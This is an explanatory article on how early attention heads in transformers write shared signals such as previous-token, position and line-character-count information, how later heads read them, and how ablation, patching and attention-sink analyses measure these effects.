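# Shared signals written by early attention heads and how their causal effects are measured

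## What is a shared signal, and how does one attention head pass it to others?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, contains attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. The heads are arranged in layers that run one after the other. Some heads write information, such as the identity of the previous word or a word's place in the text, that many heads in later layers then use. This information is called a shared signal, or broadcast variable. Researchers study such signals as part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activations. Much of the difficulty is in measuring a signal's effects, because an early head can influence a great deal of later computation while adding almost nothing to the output itself. A head is "early"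 if it comes before the heads that use its signal. In the best-known example, the early head is in layer 0 of a two-layer model, and in another it is in layer 4 of a twelve-layer model (layers are numbered from 0).

### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads that researchers still use as a test bench, this vector has 768 entries. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a plain sum:

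$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token.

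A component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) treats each head and each MLP as such a component, with its own additive update. A head in layer 2 has no direct connection to a head in layer 9, so it can affect the later head only by changing the sum that the later head reads.

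*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes several consequences of this arrangement. A vector added in layer 0 is still part of the input to layer 9 unless some component in between adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this, such as MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. In many models, a single head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands, so two heads can write to separate parts of it without much interference. A shared signal is possible because reading a vector leaves it in the stream, so ten later heads can each multiply it by a different matrix.

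### What one head computes

At position $i$, a head takes a weighted average over that position and all earlier ones, and writes the result:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern. They are positive and, for each $i$, sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of two smaller matrices, a value matrix that extracts content from the source position and an output matrix that adds it to the stream at the destination. Elhage and colleagues call this the OV circuit, and it determines what the head copies.

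A second product of two matrices, the QK circuit, settles where the head attends. It gives each pair of positions a score, and a softmax over $j$ turns the scores into the attention pattern:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The destination vector $x_i$ supplies the query, roughly a description of what would count as a match, and the source vector $x_j$ supplies the key that the query meets. The score is bilinear: double either vector and the score doubles, add something to either vector and the score gains a term of its own. (In models with rotary position encoding, such as the Pythia family, the matrix in the middle also depends on the distance between $i$ and $j$.)

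The two circuits can be analyzed separately because a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream when the attention pattern is held fixed. All the nonlinearity comes from computing the pattern.

These formulas leave out layer normalisation. Before each read, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and that the division multiplies the whole vector by a single number. The bilinear description therefore still holds for any one input. It is less exact under intervention, because a large new write at a position increases the spread, and the division then shrinks everything else at that position.

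### Query, key and value

Suppose an earlier head, the writer, adds a vector $w_i$ to the stream at every position $i$. A later head, the reader, multiplies the stream by three sets of weights, and $w_i$ can affect the reader through any of them.

In query composition (Q-composition), an earlier head's output at the position a later head attends from changes the later head's query. In key composition (K-composition), the earlier head's output at the source positions changes their keys, which affects whether they match the query. Both change the later head's attention pattern. Value composition (V-composition) changes what the later head copies from the positions it attends to, but not the attention pattern itself.

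Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the exact bookkeeping for the first two. Split the stream at each position into the writer's contribution and the rest, $x_i = \bar{x}_i + w_i$, and the reader's score falls into four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK} \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK} w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK} \bar{x}_j + w_i^\top W_{QK} w_j$$

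The first term does not involve the writer. The second involves it only on the key side, the third only on the query side, and the last on both. The last term vanishes whenever the weights block either side.

In value composition, one head moves information and a second head moves it onward. The pair acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Query and key composition don't create virtual heads in this way, because their effect has to pass through the softmax.

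The standard example of key composition is induction. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again some sentences later, with each name a single token. "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce that guess. The first, a previous-token head, attends one step back at every position and copies information from there, so the stream at "Lovelace" also contains a vector that means "the token before this one was Ada". The second is the induction head. Its query at the later "Ada" encodes "Ada" and matches the key at "Lovelace", which contains the previous-token head's write. The induction head then attends to "Lovelace", copies it, and raises its logit.

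In symbols, if $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, the part of the induction head's score that does the work is

$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{reader}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{writer}}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

which is large when the current token $t_i$ equals the token just before the source. This requires the matrix in the middle to match tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues checked that requirement in a two-layer model without MLPs. In every induction head they found, the eigenvalues of this matrix were overwhelmingly positive, which is what a matrix that pairs each token with itself should show. They regard the statistic as an imperfect summary. The same heads also behaved as predicted on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics offer no help.

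The model in the original paper had one previous-token head in layer 0 and several induction heads in layer 1, and the paper reported no other significant composition. However, a bug in the code for one diagram had hidden some connections. The previous-token head is still central in the corrected version, but two of the induction heads also read from a second layer-0 head, which attends to the last several tokens.

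Such a head can also write information broader than the previous token's identity. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of one previous-token head into components and examines the case where the previous token is "John". The input-side components for "John" and for names in general strongly affected two output-side components, one for following a name and one for following names like John, James or Joan. A later head that depends only on whether the previous token was a name could use the first output component and ignore the second.

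### One direction, two readers

A small invented example shows how a single written direction can steer two readers with different weights. Let the stream have three coordinates. A writer adds $(0, 0, 1)$ at one source position, the marked one, and nothing at another. Both positions had zero in the third coordinate before. Two later heads each choose between these two sources, with these scores for a query $q$ and a key $k$:

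- Reader 1: $s = 2\, q_1 k_3$
- Reader 2: $s = -q_1 k_3 + 3\, q_2 k_3$

Without the write, every score is zero and each reader splits its attention evenly. With it, the share of attention on the marked position becomes:

| Query vector | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

For the first query, the same write increases one head's attention to the marked position and decreases the other's. For the second query, the first head's attention stays evenly split, while the other head attends almost entirely to one position. Resetting the third coordinate at the marked position to zero returns all four attention weights to 0.50.

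If the writer adds $\alpha u$ at a source position, a reader's score for that position changes by $\alpha\, x_i^\top W_{QK} u$, up to the constant scaling. The vector $W_{QK} u$ depends on the reader's weights and determines which queries respond to the signal and whether their scores rise or fall. Different heads can therefore use the same signal differently.

A signal that works through keys has to differ from one position to the next, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the writer adds the same vector at every source position, all the scores for a given query change by the same amount and the key-side effect cancels.

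### Four tests

Almost every attention head writes something that a later head could read, so the term "shared signal" needs a definition that lets evidence rule out a candidate. A signal is shared if it meets four conditions: few heads write it, many later heads read it, the readers respond to the same direction or low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and intervening on that direction or subspace changes many readers at once.

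Previous-token information largely meets the first two tests. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies small masked diffusion models, language models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text and can therefore use the token on either side. Every training run produced one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in layer 0, and a group of induction heads in layer 1. These induction heads placed 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention on the expected source, while the next-highest head placed only about 0.03, so the readers are clearly separated from the other heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang finds that head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, has the strongest key-side coupling into each of the model's five induction heads. This result comes from the weights alone, so it establishes that the channel exists but, as Wang states, does not measure what passes through it on a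 given text. In larger models, it can be harder to call the writers "few". *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and nine in OLMo 1B.

The third test is stricter than it may look, because a head in GPT-2 small can write into as many as 64 dimensions. Five readers might each use a different part of that output, and the head would then be sending five separate signals rather than a shared one. The number of dimensions a shared signal needs depends on its content. A single direction is enough for a yes-or-no flag, but not for the identity of the previous token, which has tens of thousands of possible values.

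The fourth test requires an experiment, usually ablation or activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on a different text. The change in the model's loss, or in a logit difference (the logit of one candidate token minus that of another), measures how much the result depended on the information in that output. Activation patching runs the model on one text but replaces a chosen activation with its value from another text. If the prediction moves towards the one that fits the other text, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), for instance, copies each head's output from a clean prompt into the same position in a corrupted one and records whether the probability of a later piece of a multi-token word changes.

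Ablating a whole writer is only a rough version of the fourth test, because it removes everything the head wrote, shared or not. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating the previous-token heads reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05 percent to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00 percent to zero in OLMo 1B, while ablating matched random heads caused no drop. This is weak evidence because both models' accuracy was so low to begin with.

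Wang's main experiment deletes two directions from the stream at the input of every layer, in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. It measures induction gain, which is how much more easily a model predicts the second copy of a random sequence than the first. The deletion destroyed 82 to 96 percent of this gain, while deleting random pairs of directions destroyed 3 percent or less. But the deletion removes whatever any component wrote to the two directions. It also heavily damaged prediction of ordinary text, raising the loss by 1.3 to 9.7 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Induction evidently depends on these directions, but the experiment does not test whether one writer's signal reaches many readers through them.

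### Two meanings of "broadcast"

Researchers use the word "broadcast" for two different things. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, use it for one source position whose content reaches many others. Most positions attend to that source, and a single head copies its value vector to all of them. The update across the sequence is therefore close to rank one, meaning that each position receives roughly the same vector multiplied by a different number. They demonstrate this kind of broadcast in a two-layer toy model and look for traces of it in pretrained vision transformers.

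In the second sense of "broadcast", what one head writes reaches many heads in later layers. Wang uses the term "broadcasting heads" in this sense, for heads that are mostly in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small. A shared signal is this kind of broadcast.

A signal can be the same at every position without being used by many later heads, and vice versa. Many later heads use the output of a previous-token head, but that output is a different vector at each position, taken from the position before it. Another head may copy one vector to every position without any later head depending on it. Adding the same vector to every key does not change attention, because the softmax cancels it. So, normalisation aside, a signal that is identical at every position can change later attention patterns only through the queries.

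### Routes to the output

The vector a head writes can affect the model's prediction by several routes, most of which appear in the Ada Lovelace example.

On the direct route, the vector stays in the residual stream until the unembedding multiplies it, without passing through any later head or MLP. It also stays at the position where it was written, so what the previous-token head writes at the first "Lovelace" has exactly zero direct effect on the prediction at the second "Ada". Ranking heads by their direct effect on that prediction would therefore score this write at zero, even though the induction head relies on it to attend to the first "Lovelace".

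The write's main influence is pattern-mediated. It changes a key, which changes where the induction head attends, and only then does the correct token get copied. There may also be a value-mediated effect, because the induction head applies its OV circuit to everything in the stream at "Lovelace", including the information that "Ada" came before. Elhage and colleagues measured the total contribution of value composition in their two-layer model and found it small. The weights of GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Wang compares the coupling between each pair of heads with what random orientation would produce. On the key side, 55 percent of pairs are coupled more strongly than chance. On the value side, only 25 percent are, and 65 percent are coupled more weakly than chance. Why trained models use little value composition is an open question.

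The remaining route runs through MLPs, which can turn the written vector into something new at the same position for later heads or the unembedding to read. MLPs are nonlinear, so the effect of one write on an MLP depends on everything else in the stream at that position. This makes the effect hard to attribute exactly, unlike in a head with a fixed attention pattern, which is linear and whose output splits into one share per writer.

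In a deep model, the routes also chain together. The output of a head in layer 4 can change an attention pattern in layer 5, which changes the vector that a head in layer 8 copies, which changes what an MLP in layer 9 computes. Ordinary ablation of the layer-4 head disturbs all these steps at once, so it measures only their total effect. Separating the effects requires more selective interventions, mainly path patching, which limits a patch to chosen routes, and pattern freezing, which holds later attention patterns at their original values.

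## How do early heads tell later heads where a token is?

A previous-token head must attend to the position one step back, but the basic attention score does not itself depend on position. The word "the" would get the same score at position 5 as at position 500 unless something made the two vectors differ. Most models use a positional encoding to make them differ. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the embedding at each of its 1,024 positions, and many later models rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position.

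Position information can also arise without positional encodings. The causal mask prevents heads from attending to later tokens, so a token at position 4 can attend to four tokens, including itself, while a token at position 100 can attend to a hundred. A single head can turn this difference into a position signal.

### Counting by averaging

Take a transformer without positional encodings, and let every input begin with the same start token at position 1. Suppose one head in the first layer has identical keys for all tokens. Every source then gets the same score, and the softmax gives each of the $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$. Suppose also that the head's value $v_j$ is 1 for the start token and 0 for everything else. The head writes

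$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{1}{t}\, v_j = \frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

The number written at position $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, and the gap between the numbers at $t$ and $t+1$, $1/(t(t+1))$, shrinks much faster. The last column below gives the range of positions that could be indistinguishable to a later component that reads the number with an error of ±0.001.

| Position | Written value | Gap to the next position | Range with an error of 0.001 |
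|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.98 to 4.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 91 to 111 |
| 101 | 0.0099 | 0.000097 | 92 to 112 |

A signal equal to 1/n at position n changes 505 times as much between positions 4 and 5 as between positions 100 and 101. Larger reading weights don't help, because they multiply the error along with the signal. Rounding can also erase the difference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If another component has already written a 1 to the same coordinate, adding 1/100 and adding 1/101 give the same stored number.

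A later head that reads only this coordinate through its keys can lean towards the beginning or the end of the visible text, but it cannot pick out a position in the middle. Ignoring the constant scaling, its score for position $j$ is a weight times $1/j$. With a weight of 20, it attends about 2.7 times as much to position 4 as to position 5. Preferring position 100 over 101 by the same factor requires a weight of 10,100, which gives the start token a score of 10,100 and practically all the attention. A negative weight favours the most recent tokens instead.

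### Transformers without positional encodings

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) use this head to prove the first theorem in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, which states that there are weights with which the first layer of such a transformer writes each token's absolute position into the residual stream. The head outputs $1/t$, and a wide enough MLP after it converts this to $t$. The construction needs one head and three coordinates: one that equals 1 for every token, one that marks the start token, and one that receives the result. The proof assumes exact numbers, so it does not address the loss of precision at long range.

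The second theorem concerns the readers. If absolute positions are in the stream and nothing overwrites them, heads in every later layer can have scores that depend on the distance between two tokens. The query at position $t$ contains the pair $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$, so the score is

$$q_t \cdot k_i = \text{(content term)} + i - t$$

The $-t$ term is the same at every source, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining bonus grows with $i$, so the head attends more to recent tokens. ALiBi, a positional encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, hard-codes the same kind of recency bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the MLP could write other functions of position, which would permit more complex schemes.

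Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained twelve-layer models on tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, with and without position encodings, and compared their attention patterns. The patterns in models without encodings were most similar to those in models with T5's relative bias, which adds a learned amount to the attention score for each range of distances. They were least similar to those in models with absolute or rotary encodings. However, the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so it shows that some head in one model resembles some head in the other, but does not identify a head that writes position or the heads that read it.

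These tasks also used short sequences, with lengths of up to 20 in training and 40 in testing. The same team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on code with a context of 1,024 tokens. Within that length, the model without position encodings predicted about as well as the ones with ALiBi or rotary encodings. Around position 1,000, neighbouring values of $1/t$ differ by about one millionth, so the model probably does not depend on telling them apart. It may use a better signal, or predicting code may seldom require an exact position.

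*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that a $1/t$ signal is weaker than explicit absolute encodings, which also did better in its experiments. It attributes its disagreement with Kazemnejad and colleagues to how they trained their absolute-encoding models. They used only the first stretch of positions, so the models never saw the encodings for later positions during training.

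The variance of the hidden vectors may also carry information about position. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a 2023 finding by Chi and colleagues that this variance decreases with position in a freshly initialised model without position encodings. Averaging should produce this decrease, since the mean of a hundred roughly independent vectors varies less than the mean of four. The signal requires no start token or training, and it lies in the spread of the vector rather than along one direction. Chi and colleagues also recovered position from the hidden vectors with probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any head uses it.

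The hand-built model has one writer and one direction, and every later head can be a reader. An intervention on that direction would shift all the readers, so the model can meet all four tests for a shared signal, but this is because someone chose its weights. These studies do not establish that trained models without positional encodings meet any of the four tests. They have not isolated a writer, a set of readers or a common direction, and they do not report an intervention on such a direction.

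### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 small receives explicit position vectors, so a previous-token head could in principle match the vector for position 57 with the one for position 56. An informal forum study tested this on the model's sharpest previous-token head, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4).

In the study, averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens shared one vector, hardly changed L4H11's attention pattern on a passage of web text. The model could also still repeat a quoted string after seeing a series of examples. When the string was "apple orange", it gave "apple" or a variant more than 99 percent probability as the first word, and it did the same for "orange" when the words were swapped. Performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100.

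The fine ordering must therefore come from something else, and the causal mask is the natural candidate. The next experiment left the position vectors intact but prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, so the head evidently depends on information that attention in earlier layers writes to the residual stream.

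To isolate the positional information, the author fed the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average residual vector. The original position vectors form a helix when plotted along their three main directions of variation. By layer 2, the residual stream contains a different helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space; the main directions of the two helices differ by only 8 to 10 degrees. Averaging these later vectors in groups of ten, just before the heads that read them, badly damaged the attention pattern of L2H2, an earlier and less precise previous-token head, but had little effect on L4H11.

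The difference comes from the raw attention scores. L2H2's scores rise towards later positions, and the mask removes everything after the current token, so the current token would score highest if L2H2 didn't also penalize tokens that match it. The current token matches itself, so the penalty lowers its score and leaves the previous token with the highest one. Suppose the last three visible tokens score 3, 4 and 5, and the penalty for a match is 2. If only the current token is penalized, the scores become 3, 4 and 3, and the previous token gets 58 percent of the attention among the three.

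This also explains a failure on repeated tokens. When the same token occurs twice in a row, the previous token matches the current one and is penalized too. In the example, the scores become 3, 2 and 3, and the previous token's share drops to 16 percent. L4H11 has trouble at exactly these places, although its own scores are raised one step back and don't dip at the current token. The author concludes that L4H11 combines the outputs of at least six rougher previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3, and so repeats their mistakes. Its attention is much sharper than theirs. L4H11's attention at its second most common distance is 1 percent of its attention one step back, compared with 33 percent for L2H2.

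The least certain part of this account is how the position signal is first written. The author proposes that some heads in the first layers write the new helix by attending roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, much as in the $1/t$ construction. No experiment in the study isolates those heads. Blocking attention in layers 0 to 3 affects all 48 heads there, including the rough previous-token heads, so it does not show which of them wrote the signal. In the discussion below the study, a reader suggested that L1H4 attends evenly enough to feed L2H2, but this is a guess from its attention pattern. The claim that L4H11 pools six particular heads is also inferred, from the shape of the scores and the averaging experiment, because the study did not remove the six heads one at a time.

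The two candidate signals perform differently on the tests. The position helix occupies a small common subspace, and the six heads in layers 1 to 3 are plausible readers of it because they all show the same dip at the current token. But the number of writers is unknown. The averaging also changed the whole position-dependent vector, not just the three main directions, and the direct comparison was between L2H2 and L4H11. The averaging experiment is therefore good evidence for one reader of the helix and suggestive evidence for the others.

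The weights suggest that five induction heads read L4H11's output. The author tested this by redirecting L4H11's attention in a string the model was repeating, so that "pirate", rather than "turtle", appeared to follow "ninja". When the author also doubled the head's output, the probability of "pirate" rose to 65 percent and that of "turtle" fell from 99 to 26 percent. Without the doubling, there was little effect. The author suspects that later heads also read the rougher previous-token signals directly, which would make L4H11 one of several writers. The experiment measured only the final prediction, so it does not show how many induction heads were affected or whether they all responded to the same directions in L4H11's output.

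### Counting characters in a line

A token's position can mean the number of characters so far in its line, rather than the number of tokens since the start of the text. A model needs this character count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line has reached 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break.

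A single head could in principle do the counting. In a toy version that the paper describes, the head attends entirely to the last line break by default, and each token since then takes away a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention. The line break has value zero, and every other token contributes the same direction multiplied by its length $c_j$ in characters. After $n$ tokens the head has written

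$$\alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)$$

which is exactly proportional to the character count. Unlike $1/t$, this signal has equal steps between neighbouring counts. Its limit is that the shares run out after $1/\alpha$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the head can handle a line of 20 tokens.

In the actual model, several heads together signal where a token is in its line, and five heads in layer 0 contribute most of that signal. Each of the five uses the most recent line break as an attention sink. It attends only to the break for some number of tokens, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens. That number differs between heads, so each head provides information about a different part of the line.

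L0H1, for instance, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then favours character counts from 5 to 20 and counts against those from 30 to 80. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the break, and its output favours a count near 40. To adjust for word length, it shifts the estimate down if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters and up if they have five or more.

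Heads in layer 1 do much the same, but they also read the estimate from layer 0 and refine it. The five main layer-0 heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as MLPs.

#### Why the count is a curve

The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in the residual stream. The researchers found this curve by averaging the layer-2 stream over all tokens with a given count, which gave 150 vectors. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Each layer-0 head's output lies roughly along a straight line, and adding the outputs together produces the curve.

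A curve keeps all the vectors at a similar length. A straight line would hold the same information but would be hard to use, because keeping 150 counts far enough apart would require very long vectors for high counts, and normalisation would then squeeze them together. The curve also solves a head's problem with $1/t$. A linear reading of a single number can only rise or fall with position, but a linear map can rotate a curve so that one chosen count lines up with a given key.

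The heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the character count of the current line with the width of earlier lines. The count enters through the query, and the width, which the model stores at the line-break tokens, enters through the key. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key weights act on them, the vector for a count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

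One such head is not enough, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model has three in the same layer, each with a different offset, and their summed output distinguishes distances across the whole range. Several layers contain similar sets, usually of about three heads. Features that detect an approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the model, but they do not yet account for the next word's length. Later features combine information about the boundary and the word's length.

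#### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the main directions of the count subspace at a single early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. They compared this effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. A subspace found this way may also contain unrelated information. They acknowledge this general problem but argue that it is less serious here because the count is active on nearly every token.

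A more precise experiment changed the count without deleting it. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation over all tokens with count $c$. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the activation $a$ with

$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for many values of $c$, in three adjacent early layers. They adjusted the token before it to match, with a count six lower. Restricting the change to six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. They did the same with the two-dimensional signal for characters remaining, again with the expected effect on the prediction.

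Finally, they inserted the string "@@" into the prompt without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which in listings of code changes marks a point where counting might restart. The insertion drew some of their attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and strings that diverted more attention tended to disrupt it more. This correlation across strings links the heads' attention to the behaviour, but an inserted string can also affect a model in other ways.

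Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the work on the same model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* studies the same line-wrapping task in open models. It reports features that respond to particular stretches of a line, and that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

Of the cases here, the character count comes closest to passing all four tests. It has a well-defined common subspace, and several boundary heads read it, as do the layer-1 heads that refine it. Whether it has "few" writers is debatable. Eleven heads is a small group for a large model, but they write the signal jointly, and no single head writes all of it.

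The evidence for the last test, that one intervention changes many readers at once, is incomplete. Replacing the count in the subspace changes the line-break prediction, and the weights imply that each boundary head should then shift its attention by a different, known amount. The published results of this replacement include the prediction but not each boundary head's attention, so they don't show how many heads contributed to the change. Repeating the replacement while recording every boundary head's attention would show this.

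## Does an attention sink broadcast information or let a head do nothing?

In the toy version of character counting, a head attended to a line break whose value was zero, so that part of its attention added nothing to the residual stream. The line break served as an attention sink, a position that attracts a large share of attention from many other positions. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended as the model processed novels, and found 60 percent of the attention on sinks overall and 84 percent in layer 2. Oskin's definition of a sink is broad and includes newlines and the first 64 positions.

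In an attention plot with a row for each destination and a column for each source, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. The stripe shows where the tokens attend but not what they copy. Let $v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ be the value of position $j$, the vector a head would write if it attended only to that position. If a token gives almost all its attention to a sink $s$, the head writes roughly $v_s$ at that token's position.

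When $v_s$ is close to zero, the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Fesser and colleagues call this idle case "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction that does nothing. The sink broadcasts when $v_s$ has an ordinary length, because the head then adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

A head with nothing to do needs a sink because its attention weights must still sum to one. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy when the current token is new to the text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for a task in which a model must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. A softmax transformer that solves the task must have at least one layer where some position without a trigger puts nearly all its attention on the start token. With ReLU attention, whose weights need not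 sum to one, no sink is necessary. The paper also shows that one head in a real model has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to position 0 on Wikipedia text.

### Telling the two apart

Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong idle sink must have a small value. Suppose every token in a group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for these tokens is never longer than $\delta$. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value in the sequence, then

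$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The proof splits the output into the sink's contribution, which is $v_s$ scaled by at least $1-\epsilon$, and the other tokens' contribution, which has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The other tokens can therefore cancel at most that much of the sink's contribution.

Suppose the longest value vector has length 8 and the head's output has length at most 0.1. If the sink gets at least 95 percent of the attention, its value vector can have length at most (0.1 + 0.4) / 0.95 = 0.53. At 99 percent, the limit is 0.18. At 50 percent, the limit is 8.2, which doesn't restrict the sink's value because no value vector is longer than 8. The values receiving the other half of the attention could cancel the sink's contribution.

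By contrast, a broadcast sink makes the matrix of the head's outputs, with one row per token, close to rank one. Each row is roughly $v_s$ times that token's attention to the sink, and the remaining attention changes it by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$.

Any small disturbance raises the exact rank of real activations, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank instead, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its perpendicular directions. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal ones give 3. A low stable rank alone does not identify a broadcast, because a tiny shared vector also produces one. The other diagnostic is the value norm ratio, the length of the sink's value divided by the typical length of the other values. A ratio near zero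 indicates an idle sink, while a broadcast sink has an ordinary ratio and a stable rank close to one.

### Tests in toy models

For the idle case, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 tokens. The head had to write nothing for some tokens and the token's exact negative for the others, so a head that always wrote zero would fail. Position 0 held a constant token that the task did not otherwise use. The trained head gave position 0 over 99 percent of its attention when it had to write nothing and about 1 percent when it had to write something. The value vector at position 0 had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary token.

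For the broadcast case, a two-layer model was trained to find the token with the largest component along a fixed direction (the source) and add a rotated copy of it to every token, so the source's position varied between sequences. In both layers, the model learned to put more than 90 percent of its attention on the source.

They then altered the sink's value or redirected the attention it received. The table gives the mean squared error on each task.

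| Change | Idle task | Broadcast task, changed in layer 1 | Broadcast task, changed in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Redirect the sink's attention to other tokens | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

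In the idle task, removing the sink's value made no difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value sent that value to every token that should have received nothing.

The broadcast results show why zeroing a value is a poor test of what it carries. Zeroing the sink value had a larger effect in layer 1 than in layer 2, but replacing layer 1's sink value with another sequence's hardly changed the output. The same swap in layer 2 made the model broadcast the other sequence's source token, and the error against that sequence's correct broadcast fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Layer 2 therefore delivers the content. The model needs some value at layer 1's sink, perhaps to help layer 2 find the source, but which source that value comes from matters much less.

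### Sinks in pretrained vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a class token, whose final vector often serves as a summary of the image. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. In three such models, including DINOv2-G, the main sink is the class token in the early layers and patches in the deeper ones.

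Fesser and colleagues computed both diagnostics for every sink they detected in DINOv2-G and found two clusters. The idle sinks are in the early to middle layers, and their value vectors are less than a fifth of the ordinary length. The broadcast sinks are in deeper layers, with value vectors of ordinary length and updates of nearly rank one. So heads do nothing at most of the early sinks in this model, and the vectors that the deeper sinks broadcast have fewer later layers to affect.

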